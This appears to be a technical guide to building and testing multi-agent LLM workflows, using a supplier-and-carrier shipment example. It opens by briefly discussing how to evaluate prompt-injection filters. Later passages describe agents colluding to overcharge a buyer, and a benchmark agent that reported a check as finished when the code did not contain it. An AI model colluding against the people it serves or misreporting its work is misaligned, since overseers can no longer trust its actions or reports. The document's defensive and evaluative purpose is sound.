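A test of any defence has to measure both harm and successful work, because a planner that rejects every message would prevent harm but complete no work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies from partners contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of these stops nine. If it also blocks 5% of the 990 honest replies, it delays about 50 of them, and an employee has to review about 59 messages to find the nine injections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a bad order and of a late truck. The manufacturer should run the same orders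 with and without the defence and count both the harmful actions and the bearings that arrive on time. The test should include attacks written to get past that defence, because a filter that stops only familiar wording may fail as soon as an attacker tries something else.

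## Getting agents to agree on meaning, state and division of work

A signature can show that a reply came from the supplier, but the planner may still misread it. Suppose the supplier packs bearings ten to a box and the stock agent replies "40 units available". The reply passes every format check, but "units" could mean boxes or single bearings, so the reply could refer to 400 bearings or only 40. "Available" could mean on the shelf, unreserved or deliverable by Friday.

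### Fixing the meaning of messages

KQML and FIPA-ACL, two languages for software agents from the 1990s, label each message with the kind of act it performs. Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications* counts 22 such labels in FIPA-ACL, including inform, request, propose, agree, refuse and cancel. In an example from FIPA (2000), the standards body behind the language, one agent asks another to deliver a box, and the second agrees but gives the job a low priority. In the same format, the planner could write:

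```lisp
(request
  :sender planner
  :receiver delivery-agent
  :content (action delivery-agent
             (deliver order-5521 plant-dock))
  :ontology road-freight
  :reply-with booking-17)
```

Ordinary code can recognise this as a request and tell an "agree" from an "inform" without interpreting a sentence. The label doesn't define "available", so the `ontology` field names a shared vocabulary that does. Somebody has to write that vocabulary, and every developer has to implement it.

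The designers defined the labels by what the agents believe and want. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) give an early definition of "request". The planner may request a truck only if it believes that the delivery agent can book one, that the delivery agent believes this too, and that the planner itself wants the truck. After the request, the delivery agent should believe that the planner wants the truck.

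The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check such conditions. His *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) observed that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate. As Agent Communications Vault's *Agent Communication Languages* summarises the argument, a definition based on beliefs is untestable because we can't read agents' minds. If the stock agent sends "inform: 40 available" and the shelf is empty, the manufacturer can't tell whether the agent broke the rules of the language or was sincerely mistaken. LLMs make this harder, since even the supplier's engineers can't reliably determine what their model believes.

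Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. In place of "40 units available", the stock agent could send a commitment with these parts:

- Who owes it: the supplier
- To whom: the manufacturer
- Condition: the planner confirms the order by 15:00 today
- Content: 40 boxes of ten BRG-6205 bearings, delivered to the plant's dock
- Deadline: 06:00 on Friday

If the planner confirms in time and the boxes aren't at the dock on Friday morning, the supplier has broken its commitment, regardless of what its agent believed. Defining the commitment this way replaces a vague word with an event both sides can observe. It doesn't ensure that the supplier can deliver, and the companies' contract has to state that an agent's commitments bind its owner.

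Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, also argues against a fixed set of message types, because a standard meaning rarely suits a particular application, so developers add their own without documenting it. He proposes that each application define its own message types through commitments.

Du and colleagues give two other reasons why KQML and FIPA-ACL stayed mostly in research prototypes. Neither had Internet-scale addressing or verifiable identities. A2A has made progress on both, but Du and colleagues call its semantics "modest". The supplier and manufacturer can put a commitment in an A2A message as structured data, but they have to design the fields themselves.

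### Letting agents negotiate a format

Designing those fields with every new partner takes time. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the agents do it. Its system, Agora, addresses a trade-off between versatility (carrying many kinds of message), efficiency (costing little to run) and portability (taking developers little work to support). Natural language is versatile, but each message requires a call to an LLM. A fixed banking interface is cheap to run and easy to support, but it handles only banking.

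Agora changes the format according to how often the agents need it:

1. Two agents start in natural language, with an LLM on each side.
2. If they expect to repeat the exchange, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages.
3. Either side can have its LLM write a routine, ordinary code that follows the document.
4. Later messages include the document's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text. The receiver uses the hash to find the right routine and doesn't have to call an LLM.
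5. If a routine fails, the agents return to natural language.

In one demonstration, a tour company's agent needed weather forecasts from another agent. The two agents agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that a reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rain in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in natural language, so the format paid for itself by the third use.

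Marro and colleagues then ran 1,000 requests through a network of 100 agents. The LLM calls cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. Only 15 of the agents offered services, so the same kinds of request recurred often, which favours Agora. The comparison covers cost but not whether the answers were correct, and the models date from 2024.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) rates Agora as versatile but inefficient, because negotiation adds tokens and delay. That is fair for a first exchange, but much less so after many exchanges using the agreed format. The manufacturer might save money by negotiating a format for daily stock queries, but probably not for one emergency booking with a new carrier.

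A matching hash proves only that both sides have the same document. If the document defines `available` as "an integer", the supplier's routine could count every box on the shelf while the planner's routine treats the number as unreserved stock. The agents could catch this mismatch by including worked examples in the document. For example, with 40 boxes on the shelf and 15 reserved, `available` must be 25. Each company can then test its routine on the same examples before using it.

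### Two promises from one stock

Even with an agreed definition, a figure can be out of date. Suppose the manufacturer finds ten boxes at another plant, so the planner now needs only 30. The supplier has 40 unreserved boxes and two agents that sell them:

1. The stock agent reads the database for the planner and gets 40.
2. The supplier's sales assistant reads it for another customer and also gets 40.
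3. The stock agent promises the planner 30 boxes.
4. The sales assistant promises the other customer 30 boxes.

Both agents read a correct figure, but together they have promised 60 boxes when only 40 are available. Ordinary programs can make this mistake too, though they usually act within a few milliseconds of reading the figure. An LLM agent may take a minute to write its reply, or wait an hour for a buyer's approval, while the old figure stays in its prompt.

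Database engineers have several standard remedies:

| Method | What happens to the second promise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The sales assistant can't use the record until the stock agent has finished | A slow or crashed agent blocks everyone else |
| Version check | The database rejects the second change because the record has changed since the assistant read it | The assistant has to read the record again and retry |
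| Reservation | The first 30 boxes are on hold, so the assistant sees only 10 | Customers can hold stock that they never buy |
| Single owner | One program handles all orders in turn and refuses the second | If that program fails, all sales stop |

A lock suits a change that takes milliseconds. Nobody should hold one while a model thinks, and the supplier wouldn't let another company's agent lock its database at all. A version check avoids the waiting. If both agents read version 7 of the record, each would send a command like this:

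```sql
UPDATE stock
SET unreserved = unreserved - 30, version = version + 1
WHERE part = 'BRG-6205' AND version = 7 AND unreserved >= 30;
```

The first command changes the record to version 8. The second changes nothing because the record is no longer at version 7, so the sales assistant has to look again and finds 10 boxes. This works only if each agent updates the record before making its promise.

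A reservation fits the late shipment best because the planner needs both the bearings and a truck. The planner could hold the bearings until noon, look for a truck, and then confirm both. If it finds no truck, it releases the bearings, and if it crashes, the hold expires at noon. The supplier's program still needs a lock or a version check when it creates the reservation, and it should limit how much one customer can hold.

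Neither MCP nor A2A provides these methods for the supplier's stock. A2A does give each task a single owner, since only the carrier's server can change the state of `task-58`. That settles whether the task is still running, but it doesn't stop the carrier from assigning one truck to two tasks. An MCP basket handle identifies a list of items but doesn't reserve them unless the supplier has programmed it to. The supplier could add a `reserve_stock` tool that returns a reservation number and an expiry time, which the stock agent should pass to the planner.

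### Pairs of coding agents

Two agents often fail when they have to divide overlapping work themselves. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task consists of adding two features to the same code. The researchers first confirmed that one program could contain both features, but their own separate solutions for the two conflicted in 77.3% of tasks.

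Each agent had one feature to write and worked on its own copy of the code. It couldn't see its partner's copy, but it could send messages at any time, which appeared in the partner's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they had a single agent write both features.

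| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Across all five models, pairs of agents solved 46% fewer tasks than a single agent. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, which doesn't match these counts. Part of the loss comes from the setup, because the single agent could see all of its own changes and had nothing to merge. But agents from two companies usually can't see each other's work either, so the setup is realistic for a case like the late shipment.

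Larger groups did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

Messages barely affected success in CooperBench. Pairs of agents had an average success rate of 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, although some agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. But messages reduced clashes between edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits clashed 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do.

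In one case, two agents had to add options to a function that groups items in a list. One option determined whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same value. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent stated the correct default setting and the other later reported the opposite, but neither noticed the contradiction. The phrase "40 units available" could cause the same kind of failure between the planner and the stock agent, even if they cooperate in dividing the work.

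The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

- Expectation (42%): one agent clearly described its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work didn't exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised a check at particular lines and reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- Communication (26%): the agents didn't exchange the information they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

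Fifty runs are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. But in roughly three-quarters of them, the problem was what an agent did after exchanging messages, so a better message format alone would not have fixed it.

### Later attempts to close the gap

In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reported the researchers' view that models need training in collaboration, not just better prompts. Results from the same year suggest that better structure can also help a lot.

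The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports a rerun with GPT-5.5. A single agent passed 56% of tasks, and two agents working as equals, who could share code through Git, a version control system, passed 51%. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to about five. The model, the agent software and the access to shared code all changed between the runs, so it is unclear which of them narrowed the gap.

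A third arrangement beat the single agent, with a success rate of 61–62%. One of the two agents led, and both shared a task list and notes. The lead combined the two features and reran the tests, so it alone was responsible for the final code. In a smaller experiment, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. The team took longer than a single agent because the lead worked for about two minutes after its partner had finished. CooperBench does not report token use.

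In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents turned repeated failures into rules that the surrounding program enforces. After several broken interfaces, for example, they might require a review of every interface change. In a separate experiment, new agents passed 25.4% of test cases with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when the program also enforced them. This is evidence for checking commitments in code, although the benefit of enforcement over reading is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 0.7 to 15.6 points).

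Relic reports a score of 79.1% on CooperBench after excluding 183 of the 652 tasks as faulty. On all 652 tasks, it scored 63.0% and the team with a lead scored 63.5%, though the two used different models. On 47 tasks with the same model, Relic solved 28, a single agent 26 and an ordinary pair 13. Relic's rules therefore roughly made up for the loss from splitting the work, but its two-task advantage over a single agent could easily be chance.

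The planner's situation is closer to the one in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where agents work for different people who may not know about each other. In one group of tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, and a simple merge of two correct solutions fails. In the other group, the two parts have to share an interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

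| Arrangement | Same code | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

A newer model therefore didn't remove the problem. Most agents sent messages before they began editing, but their partners left about a third of those messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. Having the agents take turns recovered most of the loss and used about the same number of tokens. Mediratta and colleagues point out that taking turns would be too slow for hundreds of agents, but the late-shipment example has only three.

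When agents take turns, the second can overwrite the first agent's work. This happened in 30% of handoffs when the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits, and in 15% when it could not. With the history, the second agent often treated the earlier edits as a failed attempt at its own task. A handoff should therefore state which earlier results the next agent must keep, and why.

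Naming an owner also seems to help. In a version where each agent knew the other's request, 61% of runs succeeded when the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them, compared with 29% when they did not. Other projects divide the work before it starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) schedules agents so that no two work on the same part at once. In *Claim Plane* (2026), agents declare their intended changes in advance, though its main evaluation is still to come.

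The late shipment needs the same care once the supplier offers to arrange delivery. Either the planner or the stock agent can then book a truck, so the plant could get two trucks or none. The planner should propose that the stock agent book the truck and send the carrier's booking number by 15:00, then wait for the stock agent to accept. A booking number is more useful than a "done" message because the planner can verify it with the carrier. If no number arrives, the planner should check for an existing booking before making its own.

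### Agents with different goals

In all these coding tests, a single program could satisfy both requests. But the planner's partners have their own interests, which may be incompatible with the manufacturer's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents fail to work together because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of others.

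| Failure | In the late-shipment case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Everyone wants the bearings delivered by Friday, but each agent expects another to book the truck | A named owner and a booking number |
| Conflict | Two manufacturers each need 30 of the last 40 boxes | A rule for who gets scarce stock, and penalties for broken promises |
| Collusion | A truck costs $350, but the stock agent and the delivery agent agree to charge the $500 that the buyer's token allows | A separate quote from another carrier |

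A reservation system can stop the supplier from promising the same boxes twice, but it can't give both manufacturers enough bearings. It also lets manufacturers compete by reserving more than they need. The planner could hold 30 boxes at each of three suppliers in case one order fails, which is sensible for the manufacturer but keeps 60 boxes from other customers. A supplier could respond by charging a deposit or shortening the hold.

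An agent may also gain from being unclear. The stock agent might write "40 units available" to win orders it would lose by writing "25 unreserved". A shared definition helps here only if false statements have consequences for the supplier, such as a contractual penalty.

Clearer communication can make collusion easier. If two suppliers' agents can exchange messages about the manufacturer's request, they could agree that one will quote a high price so that the other gets the order. They could do this while sending only valid messages and keeping every commitment. The manufacturer should therefore request the quotes separately, avoid telling either supplier who else is bidding, and compare the quotes with prices it paid before.

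## Keeping one agent's error from spreading

When one agent makes a mistake, the next agent usually receives it as ordinary input and builds on it, which is called error propagation. A single wrong date passed on this way can stop a manufacturer's assembly line.

### How a wrong date cancels an order

Suppose the planner has ordered the bearings and booked a truck to the plant. The carrier's booking record gives Thursday as the truck's arrival date and Monday as the invoice date.

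1. The delivery agent's model copies the wrong date and confirms that the truck arrives on Monday. The carrier could catch this with ordinary code that compares the confirmation with the booking record.
2. The planner's program receives the confirmation. Monday is a valid date, so a format check passes. A program that also compared the date with the requested deadline would find a conflict, and could look up the booking number in the carrier's tracking system.
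3. The planner's model concludes that the truck will come too late and decides to cancel the bearings. The program could require a fresh look at the booking, or an employee's approval, before any cancellation.
4. The stock agent cancels the order. If the supplier kept the bearings on hold for another hour, the planner could still reverse this.
5. Another customer buys the bearings. The truck finds nothing to load, and the line stops on Friday.

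Only the delivery agent made a mistake, and the other agents acted sensibly on what they received. The mistake gets harder to fix at each step. At step 1 the fix is one database query, but by step 4 it needs the supplier's cooperation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tried to measure this effect by correcting a planted error at different points in a workflow. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 round of work based on the error, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. This measure counts the work done before the correction, so it was almost bound to rise, and the increase doesn't show that the agents resisted the later correction.

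### Matching the remedy to the failure

A wrong date needs a different remedy from a broken server.

| Failure | In the late-shipment case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The carrier's server goes down during a booking | Retry, in a way that can't book a second truck |
| Delay | The stock agent hasn't answered after ten minutes | Time limit, then another supplier |
| Wrong answer that looks right | The confirmation gives Monday instead of Thursday | Independent check, and reversal if the planner has already acted |
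| Loop | The planner and the delivery agent keep asking each other the same question | Step limit, then an employee |

Crashes and delays are easier to handle because the program can detect them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of AutoGen agents more than 29,000 times and interfered with the messages between them. They called a failure silent if the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. Missed deadlines and lost handoffs of evidence caused no silent failures. But when part of a message's content was missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent. In one case, the agent responsible for verifying a message accepted it without three required pieces of evidence.

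Retrying is the right response to a temporary fault, but not to a permanent one. *AgentR* (2026) describes a system that retries a job three times after a network error, waiting longer each time, but doesn't retry if the account has run out of credit, because the same request would fail again. Retrying doesn't help with a wrong answer either, because a step can produce the same wrong result every time it runs (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

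A loop between two companies' agents is hard for either company's framework to detect. CrewAI's limit on identical tool calls wouldn't catch it, because the agents can repeat a question in slightly different words for hours. The planner's program should count the exchanges in each task and stop after, say, eight. This probably loses few good results. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that, in one two-agent system, conversations with planted errors averaged 8.9 rounds when the final code worked and 11.6 when it didn't.

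### Repeating an action safely

If the connection times out after the planner sends an order, a simple retry could place the order twice, as in the MCP and A2A examples. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, recommend this procedure:

1. The program attaches an idempotency key to the order. This is an identifier that lets the supplier recognise a repeated request and act on it only once.
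2. If the reply is missing, the program waits briefly and checks the supplier's records for the order.
3. If the order is there, the program stops. If it is definitely absent, the program sends the request again with the same key. If the result is unclear, perhaps because the records haven't updated yet, it waits and checks again.

The check has to cover the whole order. An order record may exist without a quantity, so a program that looks only for the record would treat a half-finished order as complete.

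*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) showed that the key and the check solve different problems by crashing an agent's software at chosen points. In 200 cases where a request arrived again after a crash, simple versions of the software repeated the action 117 times. A version with idempotency keys, a permanent log of actions and a check of the target system never did. Without that check, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. A planner without the check wouldn't order bearings twice, but it wouldn't know whether its order had gone through.

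Because of these safeguards, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the slowdown would matter less in a live agent, which spends much of its time waiting for its model. The full version also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 cases stayed unresolved.

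The surrounding program should manage the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

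*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that when a crashed agent restarts from the beginning, its model may produce a different output. If the planner first ordered 400 bearings and, after a restart, splits the order into 250 and 150, a key computed from the order's contents will change, and the supplier will treat the new requests as new orders. The program should save each decision and its key before sending anything.

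Some actions need to be undone rather than repeated. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that retries failed calls, removes duplicates and reverses any effects that can be undone. The software helped most when an action had taken effect but the call failed before returning. The planner could use such software to release a truck after losing the bearings, but it couldn't recover bearings that another customer had already bought.

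### What checks add over ten handoffs

A simple calculation shows why checks matter more as a workflow gets longer. Suppose an order involves ten handoffs, each with a 95% chance of passing on the right information, and one error ruins the order. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%.

Now suppose a check at each handoff catches and repairs 80% of the errors. The error rate per handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success becomes

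0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%.

This assumes that the checks raise no false alarms and that errors are independent. If each check also rejects 5% of correct results, about 39% of orders will have at least one needless stop. That might only require a second lookup, but if the repair replaces a correct date with a wrong one, the check has created a new error.

The 59.9% and 90.4% figures are correct only if errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult orders, 59.9% is too low. In the extreme case, all ten handoffs fail together on 5% of orders, and the other 95% succeed. But 90.4% is too high if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

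There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but whatever the reason, a checker that makes the same error as the model it is checking won't catch it.

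Suppose the checking model answers each question itself, objects if its answer differs, and is wrong on two-thirds of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, or 33% of the time, the checker would miss two-thirds of 33%, or 22% of the errors, close to the 20% assumed above. With 60% agreement, it misses two-thirds of 60%, or 40%, and the chance of getting through ten handoffs falls to 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%.

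Choosing a checker from another company helps, but the checker may still make the same errors as the agent it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors even when they had neither in common. A company that buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get two that fail on the same questions.

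### Experiments with planted errors

Real error rates vary between handoffs, so several groups have planted errors in working systems and measured the effects. In 2024, Huang and colleagues made one agent in each of six systems introduce mistakes, in tests using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in groups of equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 9.2% and 12.1%.) The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the top agent, which can compare several versions of an answer. They tested only two systems of each type, so other differences between the systems could explain part of the ranking.

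Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. The "Challenger" is an instruction for every agent to question what it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. In one chain of coding agents, success fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when the researchers rewrote the coder's instructions to make that agent faulty. Using both remedies raised it to 75.0%. Mistakes in the code's logic did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier to spot. The agents also sometimes accepted faulty code when a comment next to it described the bug as corrected.

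Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. In systems with a central agent, the error spread much further when it began with that agent. In LangGraph, an error that began with the supervisor spread to 100% of the system, but one that began with a worker spread to only 9.7%. For CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. In the late shipment, the delivery agent is a worker and the planner is the central agent, so it is best to stop the wrong date before the planner accepts it.

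The 100% figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to rely on. When they instead put a false claim with no apparent backing in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result. Claims that appeared to have official backing spread much further.

Their remedy splits each message into separate claims, compares these with claims already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. In tests with hostile messages, the strictest setting kept the final result clean in 94% of runs. A less strict setting kept 89% clean and used little more than a third as many tokens per usable result. When the software only warned of false claims, and the planner's program could ignore the warnings, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, barely more than the 2.2% with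 no protection.

Zhou and colleagues use "flat" differently from the 2024 ranking, so their results only appear to contradict it. Under communication faults, their flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. In these flat teams, the worker's evidence also went straight to the agent that made the final decision, so a fault on the main route left a good copy on the other. When the fault came before the two routes split, the advantage was less than one percentage point. Changing to the flat arrangement recovered 19% to 27% of the failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%. For a system designer, whether a second route avoids the fault matters more than the name of the arrangement.

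*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with three Qwen models in six arrangements. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the error was in only one agent's input. If all the manufacturer's agents read the carrier's dates from one faulty feed, none of them has the information to correct the others.

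### Why voting and debate can confirm a mistake

Taking a majority vote can reduce the effect of an unreliable agent if the agents don't all make the same errors. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the company pays three times as much for the accuracy of one agent.

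Current models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Asking another model to overrule the majority isn't a reliable solution because, as *Minority Sentinel* (2026) argues, the judge tends to share the voters' blind spots.

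Debate should in theory do better, since agents can explain why the others are wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models, having three copies of each model debate one another. As a control, other copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and the gain for the third could have been chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone.

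The researchers also calculated how many independent voters the agents were worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. Three agents count as three voters if *ρ* is 0 and as one if it is 1. On questions where they initially disagreed, three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered alone.

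When a debate began with two agents against one and ended in agreement, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Many agents also seemed to change their answers before reasoning through the problem. When the researchers made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages, 49% to 65% of those that would later change their answer already gave the new one, so the reasons they then wrote are weak evidence that they had checked anything. Larger models may be harder to sway, but *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its mathematical model of debate, the agents' average accuracy is not expected to rise from one round to the next.

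### Checking against an outside record

Suppose the manufacturer asks three models whether the truck arrives on Monday. All three say it does because they read the same confirmation, which contains the delivery agent's mistake. Looking up the booking number gives Thursday, because the mistake did not affect that source.

Zhou and colleagues tested software that checked whether the evidence in a message was complete and consistent, and took a fresh reading from the source if it wasn't. When messages were partial, the software raised success from 55.6% to 100%. Passing on a second copy of corrupted evidence didn't help, since the copy contained the same error. Fresh readings also failed when the fault affected them. In chains, the software recovered all 18 runs when only the first message was corrupt, but none of 18 when the replacement was corrupt too.

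The planner needs both these checks and retries, because they fixed separate sets of failures. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9%, and checking the evidence fixed the other 32.1%.

Outside evidence can also improve answers when nobody has planted an error. Yu and colleagues estimated where errors did the most damage and gave retrieved documents to the one agent there. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and token use by 16%. On two of the three models, accuracy was higher than when every agent received documents, or within two points of it, with little more than half as many tokens.

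A record is better than another model's opinion when it is current, answers the exact question, and reaches the planner without passing through the agent being checked. If the planner asks the delivery agent to "check again", the reply comes from the same model that confused the dates. The planner can avoid this by querying a tracking service that returns the arrival date as a separate field. But the record can be wrong too. If the truck broke down an hour ago, the booking will still show Thursday until someone updates it.

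Some questions can't be answered by looking up a record. If the supplier offers a different bearing, somebody has to judge whether it will fit the motor. A second model can help, but it should receive the two data sheets and not the first model's argument. In the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, an agent's reasoning swayed the others more than its answer alone did. If the two models disagree, an engineer should decide. Even if they agree, the engineer should compare the dimensions before the planner places the order, because a wrong bearing could damage the motor.

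## Testing the combined system and finding which agent failed

The manufacturer's planner now checks a delivery date before acting on it, but the company's engineers still need to find out whether this works with the real stock agent and delivery agent. They should test each agent by itself, then each pair, then the whole task, and finally the whole task with something deliberately broken. If they start with the whole task and it fails, they have to search three companies' software for the cause.

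The supplier and the carrier need to provide test systems with invented stock and trucks. Otherwise, every test would order real bearings.

### Each agent on its own

The A2A Inspector is a web tool that checks whether an agent follows the A2A specification. An engineer enters the agent's address, and the tool fetches the agent card, performs "basic validation" (a2aproject, *A2A Protocol Inspector*, 2025) and opens a chat with the agent. According to Google's *Announcing the A2A Inspector*, the tool checks the card and the format of messages. It also displays the raw messages, so the engineer can see, for example, that an agent reports `working` when the planner expects `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.

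Ghumare recommends checking the card before writing any of the agent's logic, because the first bug is almost always there. The developer should then send one ordinary message and confirm that a task comes back, and open a stream and confirm that it starts with a task. The last test is to register a webhook and shut down the client in the middle of a task to see whether updates still arrive.

The Inspector's documentation describes only JSON-RPC messages. The carrier offers JSON-RPC for version 0.3, but the planner uses the newer HTTP+JSON interface, so an engineer could approve the old interface without testing the one the planner uses. Like Agent Spec's conformance suite, the Inspector also can't check whether an answer is correct, so "40 units available" would pass even if it were wrong.

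### A survey of published cards

APIs.io grades the agent cards in its directory, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*. To pass, a card needs a `capabilities` field of the right type, a stated protocol version and a properly formed list of skills. The 258 conformant providers mentioned earlier are 61% of those listed. Another 124 failed a major check, and 36 still published their card at an old address where version 1.0 clients don't look.

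The 61% is hard to interpret because the grading seems to mix two versions of A2A. APIs.io describes its standard as version 1.0, but it treats `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake for `additionalInterfaces`. In version 1.0, `supportedInterfaces` is the correct name, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists it as a required field. Ten of the first 14 cards that APIs.io lists as conformant are labelled version 0.3. The carrier's card follows version 1.0, so it would probably fail APIs.io's grading.

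A good card also doesn't prove that the agent behind it works. UltraSkye, in *a2a-compliance*, reports that A2A's maintainers found compliance among live agents to be "near zero". This report is second-hand and comes from the developer of a testing tool, but it is a good reason to test a partner's running agent as well as its card. UltraSkye's tool can test a running agent at any address, whereas the official conformance suite is for people who write A2A libraries.

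### Each pair of agents

Two agents can each pass their own tests and still fail together, perhaps because one uses an older library. The A2A project tests for this with its Integration Testing Kit (a2aproject, *ITK*, 2026). The kit sends the first agent a nested instruction, and each agent passes the remainder to the next. The route covers every connection once in each direction, so three agents need six messages. The kit then compares the route recorded in the last reply with the planned one. It can repeat the test with each of A2A's three bindings, with streaming and with webhooks.

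The agents in these tests are built to follow routing instructions, so the kit checks the libraries, not the stock agent. In May 2026, the kit had stable test agents only for Python and Go, and a2aproject still listed error handling, card validation and the `ListTasks` request as future work. The planner relies on `ListTasks` to avoid booking a second truck after a lost connection, so the manufacturer has to test that request itself.

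The late-shipment example has two pairs of agents to test, or three if the supplier arranges delivery. For each pair, the engineers should use the same version and binding as in production, and test a cancellation, a dropped connection and a task that pauses for a question. They should also ask questions with known answers, such as how many boxes in the test warehouse are unreserved.

### The whole task

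A test of the whole task starts with the buyer's request and ends with a check of the test databases. Ordinary code can check that there is exactly one order and one truck, that the bearings arrive before the line stops on Friday, and that the total is under $6,000.

One successful test is weak evidence that the system works, because a model can act differently each time. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. It takes 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and this assumes the test orders resemble real ones.

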